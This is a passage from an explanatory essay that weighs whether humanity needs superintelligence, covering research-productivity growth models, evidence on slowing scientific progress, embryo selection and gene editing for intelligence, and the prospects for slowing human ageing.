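The table shows the level of technology as a multiple of today's, assuming that 1−*φ* is 3.1 and that technology is growing at 1 per cent a year today. The figures are an illustrative calculation from the equation, not a forecast by Jones or Bloom.

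| Years from now | Researchers grow 1% a year | Researchers stay constant | Researchers shrink 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | impossible | 28 | 1.6 |

Growth in the number of researchers cannot continue forever. After a thousand years of 1 per cent annual growth there would be 22,000 times as many as today, and after a million years there would be more researchers than atoms in the observable universe. If the number of researchers stayed constant, technology would take about 240 years to double, and each further doubling would take more than eight times as long as the last. After a thousand years, technology's growth rate would have fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. People living then would notice almost no progress in a lifetime, but progress would stop only if the number of researchers kept shrinking.

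The result is very sensitive to 1−*φ*. With a constant number of researchers, the level after a thousand years would be 4.6 if 1−*φ* were 2, 11 if it were 1, and about 240 if it were 0.2, as it is for chips. The estimates of around 3 come from less than a century of American data, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a thousand years, let alone a million.

### What the index leaves out

*A* is an index of productivity, so tripling it over a thousand years is a larger gain than "three times today's technology" suggests. Economists usually measure *A* as total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder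 to achieve.

We therefore can't tell from the index which inventions people could make. *A* triples in a little over seventy years if it grows at 1.5 per cent a year, the average for US productivity growth. The seventy years before 2020 included the laser, organ transplants, the Moon landings and the internet. Another tripling might come from inventions as important as these, or from countless small improvements to factories and shops. A treatment that let people live for centuries would raise *A* only by making the economy more productive, though people would want it mostly for other reasons.

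The equation also has no upper limit, whereas technological maturity is by definition a limit. If maturity lay at five times today's productivity, a constant research force would reach it in about 4,700 years; at thirty times, it would take 1.2 million years. Both periods are short compared with how long the Earth will stay habitable, so under this equation slow progress doesn't prove that people can never reach maturity. It is a reason to doubt that they would keep going for long enough, and the equation doesn't account for catastrophes that might happen on the way. A productivity index also can't show whether people could defeat ageing or travel to other stars, because that depends on biology and engineering.

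### If the population shrinks

The worst case in the table is plausible. Jones points out that women in rich countries already have fewer than the two or so children needed to keep a population constant. In the 2019 UN figures he uses, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If other countries follow the rich ones, the world's population will start to fall and keep falling, rather than level off at eight to ten billion as demographers have often assumed.

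In Jones's model of economic growth, everyone has some chance of producing ideas, so a smaller population produces fewer ideas. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year and income per person initially grows by 1 per cent a year, income per person eventually settles only 60 to 90 per cent above today's level. Technology gets halfway to its final level in roughly 85 to 133 years. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

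He gets a similar result even if ideas are not getting harder to find. Income still stops growing permanently, though at a higher level, 2.7 times today's. So population decline is still a concern even if Bloom and colleagues are wrong about research productivity.

Waiting too long to respond could also make the problem permanent. Jones compares what families choose with what an ideal planner would choose, where the planner considers that every extra child might grow up to have ideas that benefit everyone. If the planner acts early, it is best to raise the birth rate, which keeps both population and knowledge growing. But after a long decline, so few new ideas are appearing that the extra ones a child might contribute are worth almost nothing by comparison. Even the planner may then choose to let the decline continue.

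This result comes from a simple model whose main assumption becomes doubtful over very long periods. A population of eight billion that shrank by 1 per cent a year would fall to about 360,000 within a thousand years, and some group would probably have stopped shrinking by then. Jones himself mentions that high-fertility groups could come to make up more of the population, such as the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average. He also notes that a small population is very different from a shrinking one. If humanity settled at one billion people, it could still reach any given level of technology, though it would take about eight times as long as it would with eight billion.

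### Are ideas the problem?

Bloom and colleagues observe research and growth, not ideas themselves. If research rises while growth doesn't, they infer that ideas have become harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examine separately whether research still produces ideas, measured by patents, and whether those ideas still produce growth. They use confidential census records from 1977 to 2021 covering all US firms with employees.

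They found that patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10 per cent typically got about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 4.8 per cent more. The number of heavily cited patents per dollar also rose, as did the number of breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. This suggests that patents had not simply become more trivial. According to an account of an earlier version of the study in the magazine Asterisk, firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

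Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link, too, was about as strong at the end of the period as at the beginning. The growth that firms' own patents don't explain did decline. Asterisk's explanation is weaker competition, with productive firms taking market share from unproductive ones more slowly than they used to. If that is right, better competition policy could restore some of the growth. But Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may be benefiting less from *other* firms' ideas. That would be much closer to Bloom and colleagues' view, because growth in the whole economy depends on ideas spreading.

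Suppose, though, that one patent is one unit of *A*. In the growth equation, the number of new units per researcher is *θA*^*φ*, which rises over time only if *φ* is above zero. The finding that patents per unit of research are rising would then imply that 1−*φ* is below 1, instead of about 3. After a thousand years with a constant number of researchers, technology would be at more than 11 times today's level, instead of 3 times. Percentage growth would still slow unless 1−*φ* were zero. So this evidence would mean that the long-run prospects of human science are much better, but it wouldn't show that human science could keep up today's growth rate for ever.

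Patents also leave out much of science, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Manufacturing firms' share of the breakthroughs fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent by the 2010s, when firms in information, management and professional services had 66 per cent. An economy can be very inventive in software and still make slow progress on rockets.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion about manufacturing in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, estimating that the return on an extra dollar of research roughly doubled between 1976 and 2018. If research productivity inside companies were falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, they argue, managers would have noticed and cut research spending, but managers have increased it. They attribute slow growth to companies' research becoming better at making rivals' products obsolete. For example, VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program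 for personal computers, faced more than 18 competitors within a few years, and Lotus soon displaced it.

But a company's return on research is not the same as humanity's. If a new product takes most of its sales from a slightly worse one, its maker can earn a great deal while the world gains little. Returns to firms can therefore rise even when overall progress is slow. In *The Productivity Paradox in US Manufacturing*, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) find that productivity in the same sector has barely grown since 2010, even though research spending rose relative to the size of the industry. This is true of industries that used to grow fast as well as those that were always slow, and of leading firms as well as followers. They take this as a sign that research has become less effective.

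Both camps accept that growth takes more research than it used to. They disagree about how much of the increase comes from nature and how much from markets and institutions. Only the part that comes from nature does much to support the claim that superintelligence is necessary, because people could change markets and institutions over thousands of years.

### Has science become less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk argued in Nature in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive over the decades. Their index counts a study as disruptive if later papers cite it but not the older work it drew on, because it seems to have replaced that work. If later papers cite both, the study counts as building on what came before. According to Clancy's summary of an earlier version of the work, the typical paper has become steadily less disruptive by this measure.

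Critics attribute much of the decline to gaps in the databases. When a database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't be recorded as citing them, so the paper gets the highest possible score for disruption. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that such entries make up a shrinking share of the data, which would make disruption appear to fall even if science hadn't changed. The objection is serious because a high score could mean either that a paper overturned its field or that its bibliography is missing.

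There is evidence for a slowdown in science beyond this index. Clancy reports that before the 1970s nearly 90 per cent of science Nobel Prizes went to discoveries published in the previous twenty years, and that the share has since fallen to about half. Part of this fall may reflect a backlog of older work that deserved a prize. When a survey asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, they showed no clear preference for those from recent decades, although far more people now work in science. Another researcher estimated how many ideas scientists are exploring by counting distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles. The number grew for most of the twentieth century and has fallen since 2005.

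New topics might make up for old ones that are exhausted. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. Most topics grew, peaked and declined, but newer ones replaced them, and the field's total output kept rising. The number of authors in the sample rose by 4.7 per cent a year, while the number of papers rose by only 3.2 per cent. The researchers attribute this gap partly to economists publishing in a wider range of journals. Paper counts don't show how much the field has learned, and economics may be a poor guide to physics or medicine.

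### What could make up for a slowdown

In the growth equation, technology depends on total research, so multiplying the rate of research divides the wait by the same factor. If 1−*φ* is 3.1, today's research force would take about 40,000 years to make technology ten times as productive. Doubling the rate of research would cut that to about 20,000 years, and multiplying it by ten would cut it to about 4,000.

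More people could work in research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones asking how many potential Einsteins the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. This reserve of talent is large, but it can be used only once. A country can raise the share of its workers in research from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, but it can't keep repeating that increase. The same page cites Jones's estimate that temporary changes account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in US incomes since the 1950s. Making each researcher more capable would have the same effect as adding researchers, and how far this can go depends on how much people can improve their own minds.

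Institutions could also get better at using the researchers they have. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) argues that we may have become worse at making discoveries, and that the remaining ones need not be much harder to make. It cites estimates that scientists spend nearly half their time on grant applications. When an eminent life scientist dies unexpectedly, newcomers enter the field and do unusually influential work, which suggests that established figures were keeping them out. In *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Mysterious Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, Gordon and Ryu (2026) attribute the slowdown in US manufacturing partly to diminishing returns, but also to a decline in public research and a shift by companies from basic science to minor product changes.

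Lehr (2026), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, tries to measure one such failure. He estimates that the wrong firms were doing too much of the research, that this and related frictions lowered US productivity growth by 11 per cent between 1975 and 2014, and that worsening misallocation explains 32 per cent of the slowdown. These effects are big for a government planning the next decade, but an 11 per cent improvement hardly matters to a civilisation that needs tens of thousands of years. Even institutions that doubled everyone's output would raise the level of technology at any distant date by only about 25 per cent, although they would halve the time needed to reach a given goal.

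AI below superintelligence could do much more, because the number of AI researchers depends on computing power rather than births. If general AI systems came to do a thousand times as much research as people do now, the 40,000 years would shrink to about 40. These systems would only have to be useful and very numerous, not better than the best human scientists. They could also keep research going while the human population fell, which would prevent the technological stagnation of the Empty Planet.

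The real gain would be less than a thousandfold, partly because many researchers working at once tend to duplicate one another's work. In one version of his model, Jones assumes that research output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, so a thousandfold increase in researchers would raise output only about 180-fold. Laboratory experiments and clinical trials would still take time, and the general models of late 2026 are much better at solving well-defined problems than at deciding which ones are worth solving. But even a hundredfold gain would cut the wait to about 400 years.

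People would get this gain only if large numbers of such systems were allowed. A ban on superintelligence alone might permit them, but a treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose might not.

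## How capable could enhanced humans become?

A society that chose not to use large numbers of AIs as researchers could still try to make its human researchers more capable. Recruiting more people into science helps only until the supply of talent runs out, but enhancement might raise ability again with each generation. Parents can already buy a weak form of enhancement by choosing among embryos by predicted IQ. Stronger methods are still only theoretical. Estimates of what these methods could achieve range from a gain of a few IQ points to minds as far above the mathematician John von Neumann as he was above the average person.

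### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors usually fertilise several eggs and transfer one embryo at a time. Each embryo gets a different random half of each parent's genes, so the embryos differ as ordinary siblings do. A laboratory can read an embryo's DNA and calculate its polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. If the trait is IQ, the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

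The gain depends on how much the predictions differ between embryos. Psychologists scale IQ so that its standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, is 15 points. If a predictor explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*² across the population. Siblings have only half the population's genetic variance, so among one couple's embryos the standard deviation is 15 × √(*R*²/2). This gives:

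expected gain = (expected best of *n* draws) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

The first term is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is about 1.54 for ten draws. If the predictor explains a tenth of the variance, the other two terms multiply to 15 × √0.05, or about 3.35 points. The best of ten embryos should therefore end up about 5 points above a randomly chosen one.

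| Share of variance explained (*R*²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.19 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 12 | 19 | 24 |

Estimates of the gain differ mainly because they assume different values of *R*². In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, which is what the formula gives for a predictor that explains half the variance. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumed that the predictor explains a third and got 9 points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, assumes that such a predictor could explain at most 14 per cent of the variance within families, which gives 6 points.

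Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo predictions, says its model explains about 19 per cent. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the company's figure of 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The highest-scoring embryo's expected advantage over an average one is 7.2 points, as the formula predicts. Nucleus's 19 per cent is above Gusev's limit, perhaps partly because short, noisy IQ tests understate how well any predictor works. In September 2026 a US advertising watchdog found that Nucleus hadn't shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ, and the company said it would appeal.

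Real gains may be smaller than the formula suggests, because a predictor can pick up differences between families that have nothing to do with a child's own genes. For instance, highly educated parents give their children both their genes and a home full of books, so a variant may predict IQ without affecting the brain. Lin, Procopio and colleagues found in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* that about half the predictive power of scores for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. If half of an *R*² of 0.10 comes from such differences, the gain from ten embryos falls from 5 points to less than 4.

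Ten healthy embryos is also an optimistic number, as Gusev points out, and the best one may not lead to a birth. When people choose partners like themselves, their embryos vary less, so choosing among them makes less difference. Predictors also tend to be less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from the training sample's, and Nucleus tested its model on siblings of European ancestry.

A 5-point gain is small for one child. Gusev notes that a person's scores typically differ by 8 points when they take a test twice in a month. The gain could matter more for a whole society, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) cites a 1952 study of 64 eminent scientists whose median scores were about four standard deviations above average. If every child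 gained 5 points and the bell curve kept its shape, about four times as many people would score that high, but nearly every couple would have to use IVF.

### Repeating the selection in the laboratory

Selecting over several generations would normally take a century or more, because each generation has to grow up. Iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, would avoid the wait. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make new embryos. After several rounds, it would transfer one of the final embryos to a womb. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos each round would add at most 65 IQ points over five rounds and 130 over ten. They give upper limits because selection gradually uses up the useful genetic variation.

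The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013) announces a paper whose abstract predicts that ordinary embryo selection will have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. It predicts very large changes only if laboratory-made eggs and sperm work in humans. Making them is still the main technical obstacle, according to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*.

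Iterated selection would also lack the feedback that animal breeders get. Breeders see each generation grow up before they breed from it, so they notice if the animals are sick or infertile. Iterated selection would go through ten generations guided only by a score. Any mistake in the score would build up from round to round, and nobody would discover it until the first child grew up.

### Editing many genes at once

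Embryo selection can only choose among the genetic combinations that a couple happens to produce, whereas gene editing could change an embryo's DNA directly. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the effects of editing many disease-related variants in one embryo. Ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and that of coronary artery disease from 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The risk of depression would fall only from 15 per cent to 9 per cent. The researchers think editing tens or hundreds of variants may become technically possible in about thirty years.

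They did not model intelligence, though they say editing could conceivably produce large changes in it. Hsu's work allows a rough guess. He compared the DNA of several thousand people and estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in cognitive ability corresponds to roughly 40 variants. At that rate, a hundred correct edits would add 2.5 standard deviations, or nearly 40 IQ points. But his sample was so small that the noise was larger than the effect he was measuring. Many variants are also correlated with a trait without causing it. If half the edits were to such variants, the gain would be about half as large.

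*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply by Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell, argues that such editing involves considerable risk and uncertain benefits. Visscher and colleagues concede much of this, including that editing on this scale is impossible today, that editing tools sometimes change the wrong part of the genome, and that a variant which protects against one disease can raise the risk of another. Carmi and his co-authors therefore have a strong case against using the technology soon, but their reply is weaker evidence about what people could do in 200 years.

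### What people have done so far

By late 2026 embryo selection was a commercial service, although the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2025) had concluded that polygenic screening wasn't ready for clinical use and that clinics shouldn't offer it. The first child from an embryo chosen by polygenic score, a girl named Aurea, has been born. Nobody yet knows how well selection for IQ works, because Nucleus's figures come from models rather than from children who have grown up.

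Heritable gene editing has produced very few known births. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. The experiment broke rules on research ethics, and he went to prison. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes how doctors in 2025 treated a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder using customised base editing, which changes single letters of DNA. They edited cells in the baby's body, so the change should not pass to the next generation.

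Laboratory work on embryos has moved quickly since then. *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, published in Biopolitical Times by a group that opposes heritable editing, describes two studies from summer 2026. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University edited two genes in early embryos without the widespread chromosome damage that older methods cause. But the edits sometimes hit the wrong places, and some embryos ended up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Kathy Niakan's team used base editing to switch off a gene and showed that human embryos can't develop without it. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. All this work involves one or two genes at a time, whereas a large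 increase in intelligence would take dozens or hundreds of edits.

### Drugs and implants

Drugs and implants could enhance adults, so the benefits wouldn't have to wait for a new generation to grow up. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate make healthy people more alert and slightly improve their scores on some tests of attention and memory. Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg have explained why a simple drug probably can't do much more. If a small chemical change made people far cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. Exceptions are possible where the drawback no longer matters. For example, a change that made the brain burn more energy was dangerous when food was scarce.

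Brain implants have let paralysed people move a cursor and produce speech through a computer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubts that they would do as much for healthy people, because the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second and the slow part is making sense of them. A faster internet connection wouldn't help anyone understand quantum mechanics sooner. An implant could help more by doing some of the thinking itself, but then much of the improvement would come from AI. Whole brain emulation would go further by replacing a person's biological brain with a computer simulation of it.

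### How high is the ceiling?

Hsu gives the best-known argument that biology leaves enormous room for improvement. He estimates that around 10,000 genetic variants affect cognitive ability, that most of them are rare and slightly harmful, and that their effects mostly add up. In a simple model with 10,000 variants, one standard deviation corresponds to about √10,000, or 100, favourable versions. A genius six standard deviations above average would have 600 more of them than the average person. Somebody with all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average. No such person has ever lived because the chance of getting that combination by luck is negligible.

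In Hsu's more detailed example, each harmful variant has a frequency of 10 per cent, and the average person carries about 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 30. Removing them all would raise ability by about 33 standard deviations, rather than 100. That would still be far beyond any human who has lived, so even a large error in the model might not change the main conclusion.

Plant and animal breeding provides some support, because it shows that selection can move a trait far outside its natural range. Breeders have selected maize for high or low oil content for more than a century, and the two strains now differ by 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. But oil content and egg laying are much simpler than reasoning, and breeders can accept declines in a plant's or hen's other traits.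 Visscher and colleagues note that modern crops tend to be more vulnerable to disease and less able to adapt to new conditions.

The assumption of additivity is the weakest point in the argument. Geneticists have measured these effects in ordinary people, nearly all of whom are within three standard deviations of the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that a genome which should add *x* standard deviations really adds *x* − *x*²/60. At three standard deviations the shortfall would be only 5 per cent, which researchers could easily miss. At 30 it would be half, and further changes meant to raise intelligence would lower it. An additive model can therefore work well for everyone alive and still be badly wrong about Hsu's ideal genome.

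Most genes also affect more than one trait. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change in one trait might not survive, and that variants with large effects tend to be rare because natural selection has worked against them. IQ scores rank people against one another, so nobody knows what a score 30 standard deviations above average would mean in practice.

The human body also limits how capable enhanced people could become. A bigger brain needs more energy and a bigger skull, though caesarean births and plentiful food make this less limiting than it was for our ancestors. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and their signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second, while computer chips switch billions of times a second. No genetic variant that people carry today makes neurons nearly as fast as electronics.

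Enhancement would also be slow. Even if every method worked, an enhanced child would need 20 to 30 years to grow up and learn a field, and parents and doctors would need longer to be sure that the changes were safe. By contrast, developers can copy a trained AI system as soon as it is ready.

### Speed, numbers and quality

These limits affect some kinds of superintelligence much more than others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

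Enhanced people could not become a speed superintelligence, since they would still think with neurons, but they could much more plausibly form a collective one. Suppose that editing raised test scores by 2.5 standard deviations, roughly the gain expected from a hundred correct edits. About one edited person in 15 would then score at the level of the eminent scientists Hsu mentions, compared with about one person in 30,000 today. Even if only 1 per cent of children had the edits, there would be about 20 times as many people at that level. If research sped up in proportion, making technology ten times as productive would take about 2,000 years, instead of the 40,000 that today's research force would need. The speedup would probably be smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work and scientific progress takes more than high test scores.

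Most of these people would be no smarter than the best scientists alive today, so they would not individually be superintelligent. Whether anyone could become a quality superintelligence depends on Hsu's ceiling. Bostrom thinks biological enhancement could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, though he expects machines to have far greater potential eventually. Hsu points out that humans and chimpanzees differ at only about 1% of positions in their DNA, so a modest genetic difference can produce new mental abilities. But much of that difference is in genes that all humans share, so reshuffling the variants people carry today would not repeat a change of that kind.

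Bostrom also argues that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. He thinks ordinary humans have the same indirect reach too if they can eventually build superintelligence. This makes it harder to claim that a speed superintelligence is physically necessary for a goal such as curing a disease, since speed mainly changes how long the work takes. A speed superintelligence could still be necessary in practice.

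### Should people enhance their children?

Enhancement is an alternative to superintelligence only if people are willing to use it, and many object to it. The eugenics movements of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries led to forced sterilisation and, under the Nazis, mass murder. Visscher and colleagues reply that modern genetic medicine is voluntary and is meant to benefit the future child. But parents may feel pressure to enhance their children if other parents do, and countries may feel similar pressure if their rivals adopt enhancement.

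Genome editing could also worsen inequality, because the rich could turn their social advantages into biological ones. Visscher and colleagues calculate that inequality in disease risk would rise at first and fall below its present level only after more than half the population had edited genomes. They suggest that governments could first fund editing for the people with the highest genetic risk.

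Children also can't consent to changes that they will pass on to their own children. Defenders answer that no child consents to unedited genes either. That is a fair reply about consent, but it doesn't make a harmful mistake any less serious. Allowing only combinations of variants that already occur in living people would make editing safer, but it would also keep enhanced people close to the best of today's humans. Other critics worry that selecting against a condition insults people who have it. Visscher and colleagues answer that medicine can oppose a disease without disrespecting patients, but this reply is harder to apply to low intelligence, which is not a disease.

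Public opinion is less hostile than these debates might suggest. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports that 61 per cent of study participants were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 per cent of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. Experts are more cautious. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose heritable editing for at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. That delay would be short if civilisation lasts for thousands more years.

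### Preparing the way for superintelligence

As Bostrom notes, Yudkowsky and Soares want genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity build superintelligence safely. If a failed first attempt would kill everyone, researchers couldn't learn from failure as they do in other fields. They would have to recognise in advance which plans would work, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers can. The idea of using enhanced people for this is older than their book. In 2013, MIRI said that iterated embryo selection was strategically relevant to "Friendly AI", its term at the time for AI that is reliably good for people.

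In Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, enhancement is a route to superintelligence rather than a substitute for it. If editing hundreds of variants becomes possible around 2055, as Visscher and colleagues' estimate suggests, the first edited researchers would start work around 2080. Iterated selection might be ready earlier or later, but those children would have to grow up too. The plan's worldwide ban would therefore have to last more than half a century. Without a ban, cleverer researchers might help companies build dangerous AI sooner.

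Greater intelligence also wouldn't guarantee that the team had good motives. Visscher and colleagues warn that people with radically different psychologies might develop very different values. Enhanced humans would at least have human brains and upbringings, so their motives would probably be easier to understand than those of a new kind of machine. But a government that relied on a small group of people much cleverer than everyone else would have trouble checking their advice.

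If the plan worked, it would also weaken the case that superintelligence is necessary. People who could make superintelligence safe could probably make great advances in medicine and engineering too, so humanity might be able to achieve many of its goals without building superintelligence.

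## Can ageing be defeated without superintelligence?

Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If people could do this without superintelligence, they wouldn't need it for one of its main expected benefits. The hardest part is probably defeating ageing, which would mean stopping death rates from rising as people get older. People would still die in accidents, wars and epidemics, but Bostrom puts a healthy 20- to 25-year-old's risk of death in a developed country at only 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year. If their risk stayed at that level, they would live about 1,400 years on average.

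### Why curing diseases isn't enough

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of dying grows by roughly the same percentage every year. His law is:

*m*(*t*) = *α* · e^(*βt*)

Here *m*(*t*) is the death rate at age *t*, *α* sets the overall level and *β* sets how fast the rate rises. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the law to US men between 2010 and 2019 and gets *α* = 0.000058 and *β* = 0.085, so the death rate doubles about every eight years. By this formula, a man's chance of dying within a year is about 0.2 per cent at 40, 1 per cent at 60, 5 per cent at 80 and 26 per cent at 100. Recorded death rates climb more slowly after about 80, but *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* argues that mistakes in the records make the rates at these ages look too low.

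If medicine halved the death rate at every age, an 80-year-old would have the same risk of dying as a 72-year-old has today, and everyone would live about eight years longer. The table uses the same formula to show what this and other changes would add to the average life of a 30-year-old man.

| Change from age 30 onwards | Years added |
|---|---|
| Death rates fall by 50 per cent | 8 |
| Death rates fall by 90 per cent | 27 |
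| Death rates fall by 99 per cent | 54 |
| Death rates double every 16 years instead of every 8 | 34 |
| Death rates stop rising | about 1,300 |

Halving the speed at which the risk of death rises with age would add more years of life than preventing nine-tenths of deaths at every age. Curing a single disease would add much less than either. If one disease caused a quarter of deaths at every age, curing it would add only about three and a half years, because the people saved would soon die of something else.

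The other diseases of old age become more dangerous at a similar pace. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* found that by 2020 death rates from cancer and cardiovascular disease were both rising by about 10 per cent with each year of age. *Hacking Aging* notes that rates of new cancers and strokes also double with age about as fast as death rates do, and suggests that a single process drives them all. If so, one treatment might slow them all. But several kinds of damage that built up at similar speeds would produce much the same pattern, and then doctors would need several treatments.

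*Hacking Aging* also points out that no natural law makes death rates rise exponentially. They can rise very slowly, stay constant for long periods or even fall with age. This is good evidence that defeating ageing is physically possible, since evolution, which has no intelligence, has produced bodies that age very slowly. It is weaker evidence that people can slow ageing this much in humans who are already alive, because changing a living body is a different problem from evolving a new one.

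### The demographic case against much longer lives

Jay Olshansky, who has studied trends in life expectancy for decades, and three colleagues argued in Nature Aging in 2024 that radical life extension is implausible this century. They define this as life expectancy rising by about 0.3 years every calendar year. Their evidence, described in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, comes from the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Gains there have slowed markedly since 1990. At current rates, about 5 per cent of girls and 2 per cent of boys in these places will live to 100. Even in Hong Kong, the figures are 12.8 and 4.4 per cent.

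Further gains in life expectancy also require larger and larger improvements in health. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20 per cent cut in death rates, and reaching 110 would mean eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

This is strong evidence about what medicine can do by treating one disease after another, but weak evidence about treatments for ageing itself. The paper's abstract, quoted in Farrelly's *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024), makes an exception if people can markedly slow "the processes of biological aging". Olshansky and his colleagues also concede that their limits "are not brick walls". Aubrey de Grey, a longtime advocate of extreme life extension, accepts the data but complains that the paper gives no reason to think breakthroughs in slowing ageing are implausible.

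Other demographers are more hopeful. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that some regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland are still making gains. In the 1960s many experts thought progress was nearly over because medicine had dealt with most infectious diseases, but then deaths from heart disease fell sharply. Progress against cancer and dementia could be the next surprise. But the Gompertz formula implies that another such success would add years rather than centuries.

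In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Both agreed that Austad could win only if researchers made a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of this century. Their bet is therefore about whether the breakthrough will come soon, and it might still come in 2300 even if Olshansky wins.

### Slowing ageing in animals

Rapamycin, an immunosuppressant that doctors give to transplant patients, has the best record of any drug at lengthening animals' lives. It makes cells produce less protein and recycle more of their own parts. The best-known tests come from the Interventions Testing Program of the US National Institute on Aging. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* explains that laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas test each drug in parallel with the same procedures.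 They use genetically varied mice, so results are less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one inbred strain.

In 2009 the programme reported that rapamycin lengthened the lives of both male and female mice, even though they first received it at about 20 months, late in a mouse's life. According to *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases*, researchers had generally believed that a treatment started so late would have little effect. *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation* reports that maximum lifespan rose by 9 per cent in males and 14 per cent in females in the first experiments.

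Later experiments extended lifespan further. *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* reports that rapamycin combined with the diabetes drug metformin raised median lifespan by up to 23 per cent in males and 26 per cent in females, though this wasn't significantly better than the same dose of rapamycin alone. Treated mice also had fewer signs of disease in the heart, liver and other organs. At least twelve groups outside the programme have studied rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and *Bench to bedside* calls it the most reproducible compound of its kind.

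The evidence in people is much weaker. In one small trial, 25 healthy people aged 70 to 95 took either rapamycin or a placebo for eight weeks. The trial tested whether such a study was feasible and couldn't have shown whether the drug lengthened anyone's life. Rapamycin also seems to delay ageing, which is much less than defeating it. Even if the best result in mice carried over fully to people, a 26 per cent gain would extend an average life of 80 years to about 100.

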